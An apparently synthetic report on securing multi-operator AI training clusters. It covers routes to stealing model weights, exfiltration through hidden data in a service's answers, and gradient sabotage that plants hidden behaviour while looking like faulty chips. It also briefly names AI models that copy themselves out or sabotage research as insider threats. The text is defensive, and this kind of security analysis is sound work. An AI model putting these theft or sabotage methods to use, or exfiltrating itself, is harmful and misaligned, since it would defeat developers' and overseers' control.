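# Security of GPU clusters and machine learning infrastructure across many operators

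## What a training cluster consists of and who runs it

A training cluster is a large group of servers on a fast shared network that an organization uses as one machine to train an AI model. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, which are chips suited to AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training produces a set of learned numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, even without its maker's permission.

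Securing these clusters involves protecting the weights from thieves, the training from saboteurs, and the machines themselves from intruders. It also concerns the operators, which are the organizations that run clusters for themselves or for customers. The companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models now rent from several operators at once, some of which are their competitors.

### One job, from login to checkpoint

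*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones, all of which a single training job uses. The draft adapts these zones from an earlier NIST model of scientific supercomputers, which AI data centers closely resemble. The access zone connects the cluster to the outside, the management zone holds the systems that run the cluster, the computing zone performs the computation, and the storage zone keeps the data.

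A researcher who wants to train a model with a trillion weights begins in the access zone, where a login system checks her identity and permissions and then gives her a command line or a web page to work from. Her training data come in separately through a data transfer node, a server that copies large datasets from outside storage. If the site also answers requests from the public, the access zone includes an AI gateway that routes those requests to the right servers. Guo and Tomlinson consider the access zone of an AI data center more exposed than that of a supercomputer because of all this traffic.

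She now submits the job, which consists of a program and a request for, say, 4,000 accelerators for two months. The request goes to the scheduler, software in the management zone that decides which jobs run on which machines. Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, is a common choice. Orchestration software, such as Kubernetes or Ray, starts programs across the cluster, places them on servers and restarts the ones that crash. Slurm and Kubernetes both keep an agent program on every server, so both can act on machines outside the management zone.

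A user's program is usually packaged in a container with the libraries it needs. The container uses the server's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a software imitation of a whole computer, so it uses more resources but isolates the program better from everything else on the server.

In the computing zone, each server has ordinary processors and several accelerators, and each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory. No single accelerator can hold a trillion weights, so the training software spreads the model and the data over thousands of them. This requires a very fast internal network, called the fabric. NVLink connects accelerators within a server or rack, and InfiniBand or a specialized form of Ethernet connects the racks. Much of the traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's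 memory without involving the other machine's processor.

The fabric has to be this fast because of what happens at every step of training. Suppose *n* groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model. Each group works through its own slice of the data and calculates a gradient *g*, the direction in which the weights should move. The cluster then averages the gradients, and every group applies the same update:

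*w* ← *w* − *η* · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Here *w* stands for the weights and *η* for the step size. Engineers call the averaging an all-reduce. One slow server holds up all the others, and a wrong number from one server ends up in every copy of the model.

The servers also connect to a second, more ordinary network, the frontend, which leads to the internet. Many operators connect the servers to it through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. The DPU often enforces the rules about whose traffic may go where.

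The storage zone has layers too. The bottom layer is object storage, which can scale to enormous sizes because it supports little more than storing and retrieving objects. Faster file systems and the servers' local flash drives hold the data the job needs soon. Training reads data in large batches and frequently writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Checkpoints are necessary because hardware in a large cluster fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed server can halt a run of several weeks.

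At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. A common training method (the Adam optimizer in mixed precision) keeps another twelve bytes per weight of running averages and more precise copies, so a full checkpoint comes to about 14 terabytes, but a thief needs only the two terabytes of weights. Copying them would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit internet connection and 40 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link, a normal speed inside a modern cluster. The research organization RAND (2024) assumes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent. That assumption is reasonable for data leaving a site but much less so for data moving within it.

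When a server fails, administrators use the management plane, the part of the management zone that configures, updates, monitors and power-cycles the machines. It controls each server through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that works even when the main system is off. Administrators reach the BMC over a separate network and can use it to restart the server, change how it boots and replace its firmware, the low-level software inside the hardware components. Because the BMC works independently of the operating system, security software on the server may never detect what happens there. Once the server is back or a spare has replaced it, the job resumes from the last checkpoint.

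Some training runs no longer fit in one building. Microsoft connects data centers at separate sites with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together, which means the links between sites also need protection.

### Who runs the machines

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an unusually well documented case because it described its major contracts when it filed for a stock market listing in 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26.

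A large share of Anthropic's computing power comes from hyperscale clouds, the general-purpose cloud businesses of the biggest technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists minimum commitments of $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, over terms that end between 2033 and 2036. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it.

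Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Anthropic has signed for up to $44.6 billion of capacity with Nscale and about $41.3 billion with Lambda. It also rents from CoreWeave on undisclosed terms. According to Techzine's *Anthropic leases data center capacity from CoreWeave*, CoreWeave runs 43 data centers, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A poor security practice at CoreWeave could therefore affect all four of these rival developers.

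AI companies run their own clusters, and some rent out spare capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 GPUs (The Decoder, *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*). According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic rents capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX, which develops the competing model Grok, was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic might have to move out of a competitor's data centers, and wipe everything it leaves behind, within three months. Anthropic is also becoming an operator. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported its plan to set up its own data centers, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes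 a shift from a "cloud-only model" toward dedicated sites and chips that Anthropic leases directly.

Many operators rent space from a colocation landlord, who provides the building, power and cooling but not the computers. These operators depend on their landlords to fulfill their own contracts. For example, either Lambda or Anthropic can cancel $34.9 billion of their contract if Lambda does not secure a lease on the facility in time. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter tally of Anthropic's obligations by Cape Fear Advisors, includes a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus of the landlord TeraWulf. It also mentions a financial vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, so the owner of the hardware can be a separate party too.

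Resellers rent accelerators from an operator and rent them out again, so the final customer has no contract with the people who configure the machines. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt found such "tenants of tenants" on one platform they tested for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Anthropic uses seven outside operators: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave. It also has a $50 billion data center investment with the neocloud Fluidstack. Broadcom (about $161.2 billion in rent for TPUs) and AMD are suppliers too, but they are not counted as operators because they provide hardware under their contracts. Some of this capacity does not exist yet. Any site that runs a model needs that model's weights, so the number of places where someone could steal Claude depends on which sites run it, not on the number of operators. Anthropic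 manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

Anthropic is not an outlier here. Nanos and colleagues name OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon as renters from neoclouds too.

### What a tenant controls

A tenant is a customer who uses part of an operator's infrastructure. Tenant isolation means the measures that stop one tenant from seeing or affecting another. How much isolation the operator has to provide depends on what the tenant rents. With bare metal, the tenant gets whole physical servers and administrator rights on them. With a virtual machine, the tenant gets a slice of a server, and a program called a hypervisor keeps the slices apart. With a shared container, several tenants' programs run on one kernel.

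| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machine | Shared container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, switches, BMCs | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Server firmware | Operator, though the tenant's rights may reach it | Operator | Operator |
| Host operating system | Tenant | Operator | Operator |
| Kernel beneath the tenant's programs | Tenant | Tenant | Operator, for several tenants at once |
| Training code and data | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
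| Barrier to a neighbor on the same server | No neighbor | Hypervisor | The common kernel |

Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design to separate tenants with containers alone, and less serious but still risky to rely only on virtual machines. They report that frontier developers use bare metal and generally leave the neocloud with read-only access. Bare metal appeals to these developers because no other tenant shares the server and the neocloud does not run the operating system.

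On a bare-metal server, the operator still controls the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the network and the entry point, and other tenants may share the network fabric. A tenant with full rights over the server may also be able to tamper with its firmware before it passes to the next tenant. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code in firmware survives a wipe of the operating system and even a new hard drive.

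### What is at stake, and who has to trust whom

Exposure of the model weights gets the most attention. RAND limited its study to this risk because the weights contain the whole result of an expensive process. Training GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost $78 million and nearly $200 million, respectively. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough hardware to run it. Training techniques can also be valuable secrets, and one may fit in a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the same framework to such secrets.

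An attacker can compromise the integrity of a training run without stealing anything, by damaging the model, planting hidden behavior in it or wasting months of work. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on AI data center security, argued that sabotage stays attractive even when a rival country has caught up and has little left to steal. She worried most about a time when AI systems do much of the research themselves and losing a few weeks might decide who stays ahead. That scenario is speculative, but even without it, keeping a model secret does not help a developer if someone has sabotaged it undetected.

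The third loss is control of the computing power. Intruders can use the accelerators for their own purposes or stop the owner from using them. A hijacked cluster fits only roughly into the traditional security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, because the machines may stay available to the owner while an intruder also uses them.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data and applications to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators have to protect the data center from malicious code that a tenant might bring in. For example, a hospital might send patient records to an AI company's model running on a neocloud's servers. The hospital cannot check what either company does with the records. The AI company has put its weights on machines it does not own. The neocloud runs programs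 it may not be allowed to inspect, and the more it inspects them, the less the other two can trust it.

In a training run, the user and the model owner are usually the same company, so there is one fewer party to account for. But landlords and resellers are also involved, and a three-way scheme leaves them out.

Confidential computing is part of the proposed answer. It uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while the data is in use. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software and firmware it is running, which others can check remotely. The AI company in the example could then refuse to send its weights to a server until it had checked the server's attestation. Experiments are needed to determine how far attestation can be trusted.

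### Attackers, and the claim at issue

RAND defined five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system at each level can withstand, because a defense that stops an amateur may do nothing against an intelligence agency.

| Level | What a system at this level can stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; hackers who try the same trick on everyone |
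| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

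At the lower security levels, much of the work is applying ordinary measures everywhere: strong logins and prompt updates against publicly cataloged flaws, which have CVE numbers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the highest level, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It also counts AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as a kind of insider.

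RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart offered an informal estimate that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, with some well below that. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best-equipped states.

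RAND aimed its recommendations at measures that AI organizations can take themselves, but it also warns that a second, less secure copy of the weights can undo good protection elsewhere. For a developer with seven outside operators, that risk is most of the problem. It leads to the claim at issue here, that common practice among many operators matters more than hardening a single site. "Matters more" should mean that the same money and effort produces a larger drop in the chance of theft, sabotage or hijacking across all the operators a developer depends on.

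The claim is plausible, but there are decent reasons to doubt it. A developer worried about weak operators can keep its best weights away from them. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues largely takes this approach. It confines the systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights to enclaves, each within one physical facility and on a network without outside connections. They admit that this may make training across several sites infeasible. Thiergart also said in her talk that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will require coordination across industry and government. That suggests a single company can reach SL4 alone, although she was talking about building new defenses together, not about setting a common minimum for every operator.

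The security of weights and training runs depends heavily on how many sites the developer has to trust with them. It depends just as much on whether operators fail in different ways, or in the same ways because they use the same software and take the same shortcuts.

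## How a weakness in one layer reaches a training run

A flaw somewhere in a cluster matters to a developer if an attacker can get from there to the weights or to the calculations that produce them. To do so, the attacker has to cross trust boundaries, the points where one part of the system accepts a request, program or number from another. The layout of a cluster is enough to show where these boundaries lie and what happens when one fails. Three important routes run from a user account to the stored checkpoints, from one server to the rest of the job, and from the management plane into firmware.

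### From a user account to the checkpoints

If the login system in the access zone requires only a password, an attacker who has a researcher's password can log in. Requiring a second factor, such as a hardware key, would stop an attacker who has only the password.

The attacker now submits a job. The scheduler's agent program on each server needs high privileges because it starts programs for every user, and it should drop those privileges before it runs anyone's code. This keeps users separate from each other and from the administrators, unless the attacker can make the agent start a job as another user or with the agent's own privileges. Operators can defend against this by requiring cryptographic proof of who sent each request and giving the agents as few privileges as possible.

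Storage is the last boundary. When a server inside the cluster requests a folder, the file system has to check whether the user behind the request may read it. Some shared file systems accept whatever user identity the server reports, so anyone with administrator rights on one server can open everyone's files. A stricter file system doesn't help much if the team has made the checkpoint folder readable to all its members. Giving each job its own credentials would restore this boundary, as would encrypting the checkpoints with keys that only the training job can obtain.

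*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster with 512 GPUs in 64 servers. It runs Slurm and keeps multi-terabyte checkpoints on a shared file system. Home directories are also shared, so users can move between servers without setting up a login key on each one. This is an ordinary design, and the team reports no flaw in it, but an account that works on one server works on all 64. Slurm uses a Linux feature called cgroups to limit each job's resources and clean up after it. Cgroups don't hide files, so file permissions have to keep one user out of another's checkpoints.

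Checkpoints are a better target for a thief than the accelerators' memory, where the weights are split across many accelerators and change at every step. A checkpoint holds all the weights and doesn't change once written. It is also portable by design. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a format that lets the next run resume on a different arrangement of accelerators. This helps operators recover from hardware failures, but it also helps a thief use a stolen checkpoint on a different cluster.

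An attacker who can write to the folder can also alter a checkpoint, which the job will load the next time a failure forces it to restart. To prevent this, the job can sign each checkpoint it writes and check the signature before loading it.

### From one server to the rest of the job

An attacker may instead start by controlling one server in the job, perhaps through a malicious software library in the training container. Servers in a job usually trust each other far more than they trust anything outside it, and the attacker can exploit this in two ways.

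An attacker who controls one server in a training job can try to read or change the other servers' memory. With RDMA, a server grants its peers access to certain regions of its memory. After that, its processor takes no part in their requests, so security software running on it cannot log them. Protection therefore depends on the rules about which machines may join the job's part of the network fabric and which memory regions they may access. InfiniBand enforces these rules with several kinds of keys. If other tenants use the same fabric and the rules fail, the attacker can get from one customer's job into another's.

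The other way requires no further break-in. The server's normal task is to send gradients, and its peers apply whatever they receive, so membership in the job is all the authorization it needs to change the model. To guard against this, the job has to check the gradient values themselves, which is difficult.

### From the management plane into firmware

On this route, the attacker starts with an administrator's account or access to the management network and uses it to take control of a server's BMC. The BMC can replace the server's firmware, so the attacker can then change the code that runs before the operating system. That code can tamper with the operating system as it loads, giving the attacker administrator rights on the server. The attacker can then continue along either of the other two routes.

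Guo and Tomlinson write that malicious startup code can hide in a small partition on the server's disk or in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. Erasing or replacing the disk removes any code in the partition, but code on the chip remains when the operator installs a clean operating system for the next tenant.

A bare-metal tenant can attack in the opposite direction, from the server it rents down into the firmware. The security boundary is then between successive tenants, which matters a good deal when rivals use the same machines one after the other, as Anthropic and SpaceX might if either ended their agreement.

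The defense is a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter after manufacture and that checks the firmware's signature before letting it run. Operators can also rewrite all firmware between tenants. With attestation, the next tenant could check the result instead of trusting the operator.

An attacker who steals a user account can read whatever that user is allowed to read. One who hijacks a server can reach the job it belongs to, and one who controls the management plane can reach every server it administers, including those of other tenants.

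### The arithmetic of theft

Once an attacker can read the weights, the time to copy them out is their size in bits divided by the connection speed. A trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Connection | Weights only (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) | Weights compressed 16-fold (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mb/s | 44 hours | 13 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 31 hours | 17 minutes |
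| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours | 100 seconds |
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

Most of the data in a full checkpoint is used for training rather than for running the finished model. For each weight, the checkpoint stores a running average of the gradients, a running average of their squares, and a more precise master copy of the weight, at four bytes each. Training needs the master copy because many updates are too small to change a two-byte number. The format in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* omits the two-byte working copy, and a checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion weights took up 1,863 gibibytes, almost exactly twelve bytes per weight. With the working copy, a checkpoint is seven times the size of the model, according to *LLMTailor* (2026).

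A thief who only wants to run the model can discard the averages and round the master copy to two bytes per weight. The averages are useful to someone who wants to continue training the model, because training can become unstable if it resumes without them.

Compressing the weights shortens the theft further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary compression must leave a model fast enough to use, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. A model of 7 billion weights did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suspect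 that bigger models compress better, based on the errors in the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model, but they didn't test how well that model still worked. Sixteen-fold compression of a frontier model is therefore a reasonable worry but has not been established.

### What limits on outgoing data achieve

The obvious response is to limit how much data can leave the data center. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Such a limit works whatever the method of attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that an adversary cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes if only 10 gigabytes leave the data center. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attack.

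To make the theft of 2 terabytes take a year, the site would have to cap its total outgoing traffic at about 500 kilobits per second. If the thief can compress the weights sixteen-fold, the cap would have to be about 32 kilobits per second. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a cap of 500 kilobits per second would support roughly 180,000 users, which is plenty for a developer's own researchers but far too few for a public service with 100 million users a day.

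Brown and colleagues modeled a theft from such a public service. Their thief controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to fake accounts. The theft then takes

*T* = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *u* · *s*) days,

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each user receives per day, *u* the number of fake accounts and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights, up to 200,000 fake accounts and a share of one tenth. With text alone, the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days. Compressed 32-fold, it takes 188. If every user also receives one image a day, the times are 118 days and just under 4.

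They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. Under that assumption, compression raises the chance of finishing the text-only theft unnoticed from 0.25% to about 83%. These figures depend heavily on guesses, especially about detection, and compression close to 32-fold did visible damage in their own experiments. But the model shows that a cap fitted to normal traffic can be far too loose if that traffic is heavy.

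Caps also don't protect secrets that fit in a few lines of code, stop someone from carrying out a drive, or prevent copying within the site, perhaps to a part with looser controls. They don't prevent sabotage either, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out of the site.

A developer with many operators must also send the finished weights from the training site to every site that serves the model, so it needs an approved exception to its own cap. An attacker who can use that exception, or who takes the weights at a receiving site, isn't limited by the cap. Brown and colleagues tested a cheap measure that would at least help after a theft, a hidden watermark in the weights recording where and when each copy was made. With seven outside operators, this would help the developer work out whose copy leaked. The watermark survived some further training, but they didn't test it against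 a thief who was trying to remove it.

### The arithmetic of sabotage

Call each group of accelerators with its own copy of the model a worker. Suppose that one of the *n* workers adds *n* · *d* to its gradient before the all-reduce, where *d* is any vector the attacker likes. The average becomes

(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ + *n* · *d*) / *n* = (true average) + *d*.

Every copy of the model moves by the attacker's amount, even if the attacker knows nothing about the other workers' gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single worker that does know what the others will send can set the outcome to any vector it chooses, under any rule that takes a weighted sum in which no worker's weight is zero.

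The factor *n* also gives the defender the best chance of detecting the attack. In a run with 1,000 workers, shifting the average by as much as the gradient's own length requires a message about 1,000 times longer than normal. This would be obvious to anyone who looked at the individual messages, but often nobody does. In the common ring version of the all-reduce, each worker adds its share to a running total and passes it on, so no other machine sees an individual gradient. Training teams do typically track the length of the averaged gradient, and a large *d* would show up there.

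A careful saboteur therefore has to keep each false contribution small. A worker whose false contribution is no longer than a normal gradient can shift the average by only about a thousandth of that length. But small shifts in a constant direction grow 10,000-fold over 10,000 equal steps, whereas random errors of the same size partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold (the square root of the number of steps). Later gradients tend to correct anything that makes the model worse at its training task, so the changes most likely to last are those that don't affect the training loss, the measure of the model's errors. Hidden behavior leaves the loss unchanged, which makes it more worrying than general damage. This arithmetic doesn't show whether a thousandth of the gradient is enough to plant such behavior.

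Blanchard and colleagues proposed replacing the average with a rule called Krum, which picks the one gradient closest to its neighbors. It tolerates *f* hostile workers out of *n* as long as 2*f* + 2 < *n*. But it compares every pair of workers, so 1,000 workers would require about half a million comparisons at every step, each between vectors of a trillion numbers. *Fall of Empires* (2019) showed that attackers can also defeat Krum under some conditions.

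Such rules don't help when the work is instead divided so that each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, because there is nothing to average. A wrong result early in the chain can also make honest machines further along appear to be at fault. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) put trusted machines between the stages to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights with as many as 176 workers, some of them hostile. Their method reliably caught strong attacks but sometimes missed weak ones, which they argue barely affect training. That is reassuring about disruption, but they tested only attacks meant to disrupt training, not attempts to plant hidden behavior.

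### Why sabotage can pass for a faulty chip

Chips sometimes produce wrong results without signalling an error, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites Meta's report of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six were 1.4% of all unexpected GPU interruptions in that run, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). These counts exclude corruption that nobody noticed.

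Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn for this fault and trained identical models on them and on healthy servers. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's length. When they trained a model from scratch, the loss was practically the same on every faulty server as on a healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy copy. Most of this drift seems harmless, since models fine-tuned on faulty servers mostly performed as well as the others and differed from them no more than if the training data had come in another order. But in one case the loss jumped near the end, and the finished model got every question on its test wrong.

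A compromised server would look much like these faulty ones, intermittently returning wrong numbers with no error message. The errors on Ma and colleagues' servers came in bursts, and one server calculated correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift. An operator who sees this every week or two will sensibly replace the server and carry on. The cloud company was repairing the 15 servers and returning them to service, which is good practice for a hardware fault but would destroy the evidence of an attack.

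Checks for faulty chips vary in how well they would work against a person:

- **Watching the loss** catches dramatic failures. In *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), engineers traced sudden jumps to one bad GPU. It misses quieter errors. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected errors into two small models and found that the ones with the most lasting effect barely moved the loss when they occurred.
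- **Recomputing a suspicious step** works well against random faults, which rarely strike twice in the same way. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, did this successfully on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. But malicious code on a server can give the same wrong answer both times.
- **Comparing workers with each other** is harder to fool, because the attacker controls only one of them. Xia and colleagues compare the size of each worker's intermediate results with the median of its peers. Together with their other protections, this slowed training by less than 7%. An error of normal size would still pass.
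- **Repeating the work on a different machine** is the strongest check. Ma and colleagues suggest an extra worker that repeats one other worker's calculation at each step and compares the gradients.

If that last method picks one of 1,000 workers at random at each step, it has a 63% chance of catching a saboteur that acts at every step within 1,000 steps, and more than a 99% chance within 5,000. If the saboteur acts in only ten steps of the whole run, the chance is about 1%. The method also requires healthy machines to produce exactly the same answer, which Ma and colleagues achieved on single servers with special software settings.

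### Inspecting and encrypting the fabric

A company can route its internet traffic through a device that examines every packet, but this is much harder in the fabric. On a 400-gigabit link with four-kilobyte packets, a new packet arrives about every 80 nanoseconds. The 64 servers in the cluster that Senghaas and colleagues describe could send 25 terabits per second, even with only one such link each. Any delay from inspecting packets would also slow the whole job.

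Traffic volume is also a poor sign of an attack. In a ring all-reduce, each of *n* workers sends 2 · (*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradient, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). With a trillion weights and two-byte gradients, that is nearly 4 terabytes per worker at every step. Copying the whole model across the fabric would add only about half of what one worker normally sends in a step. Inspecting the contents doesn't help much either, because gradients and weights are both long lists of numbers, and there is no simple way to tell legitimate ones from illegitimate ones.

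Encryption has to run at the same speed, which in practice means building it into the chips. Thiergart and colleagues require it for all traffic between accelerators in their weight enclaves. They found that current products fall short of their accelerator requirements in other ways. For example, the protection of accelerator memory on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's CPU, and vendors do not claim to withstand physical attacks. Encryption protects messages from outsiders who try to read or alter them in transit, but not from a compromised server that is part of the job, because that server holds the keys. It also prevents inspection devices in the network from reading traffic, so an operator has to choose between encryption and network inspection, or check traffic at the ends of each connection.

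### Training across several data centers

Spreading a training run over several sites extends the network fabric beyond one building. Guo and Tomlinson warn that these connections expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept or alter the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting two encryption devices from different suppliers in series on each link, so that a flaw in one device doesn't compromise the link. They leave open whether even this would stop the most capable state attackers.

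Limits on outgoing data conflict with this kind of training. Suppose two sites each average their own gradients and then exchange the results. By the formula above, each sends 2 terabytes per exchange, which is the size of the model. Every step therefore legitimately sends out as much data as a theft of the whole model would, and under a cap of 500 kilobits per second one exchange would take a year. The gradients are also sensitive, because an eavesdropper with an old checkpoint, the training settings and a recording of every later exchange could come close to reconstructing the current weights. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites using their one-building enclaves might exchange gradients once a day on encrypted drives.

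Sabotage also becomes easier. Within one site, a hostile worker is one of perhaps a thousand contributors. If two sites average their results with equal weight, an attacker who controls one site's contribution needs to add only 2*d* to it to shift the average by *d*. Hardening the other site does not prevent this, although checking the incoming numbers might limit it.

If the second site belongs to a different company, the run also depends on that company's scheduler, fabric and management plane. This is a reason for operators to adopt common security practices, at least for runs that span more than one company. For runs at a single site, the same reasoning favors hardening that site and copying the weights to as few other sites as possible.

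### How often the routes are open

A map of the routes doesn't show how many clusters have them open. The route to the checkpoints crosses three boundaries. If each boundary fails at one operator in ten, and the failures are independent, the whole route is open at one operator in a thousand. If all three failures come from the same careless default installation, the route is open at one operator in ten, which is a hundred times the risk with the same architecture.

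Automation makes the second case plausible. Senghaas and colleagues configure all their servers with the same scripts to keep every machine on the intended setup. Such scripts apply mistakes as well as fixes to every server, and operators that use the same installation software can end up with the same mistake. Estimating how often this happens requires testing real hardware and auditing real operators.

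## Economic models of security that depends on other operators

Since the 1980s, economists have studied what happens when one party's safety depends on the effort of others. Their models show which values would make common practice across operators matter more than hardening a single site, but they can't supply the missing data on GPU clusters.

### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever contributed to it. Before Hirshleifer (1983), economists usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of the members' contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer studied a weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and a best-shot rule, under which the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer security and illustrated them with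 city walls. A wall's strength might depend on the total work of its builders or on the height of its lowest point. If a city has several walls, its protection might depend only on the highest one.

Each of the three rules applies to some part of AI infrastructure. Theft of model weights is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose where to take it. Finding a flaw in a scheduler is closer to a best-shot problem, because one operator that finds and reports the flaw spares the others the work. Reviewing code that every operator uses is roughly a total-effort problem.

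In Varian's model, operator *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit and gains *v*ᵢ if the system holds. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*) · *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ,

where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts, and *P* is the chance that the system holds, which rises more and more slowly as *F* grows.

Suppose that *P* = 1 − *e*^(−*F*) and that a unit of effort costs 1. An operator acting alone then adds effort until *P* reaches 1 − 1/*v*. A careful operator with *v* = 20 aims for 95% reliability, and a careless one with *v* = 2 aims for 50%. Under total effort or best shot, the careful operator makes all the effort and the system reaches 95%. Under the weakest-link rule, the system reaches 50% at most, because effort beyond the careless operator's level is wasted. Their combined net benefit would be highest at about 91%, so the careful operator has a good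 reason to pay the careless one to improve, or to require it by contract. A frontier developer renting from a small neocloud is in roughly this position.

Varian's model predicts that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as a developer adds operators of varying quality, because the worst operator in a larger group tends to be worse.

Operators won't necessarily shirk, though. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less when the lowest effort counts (weakest link) than when the sum of efforts counts, and more when only the highest effort counts (best shot). Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on a neighbor to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. In Varian's model, any number of identical operators can voluntarily reach the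 level of effort that is best for the group. They can also settle at any lower level, since no operator gains by exceeding the rest. Weakest-link systems therefore suffer more from unequal operators and low expectations than from free riding.

### When an operator will pay for protection

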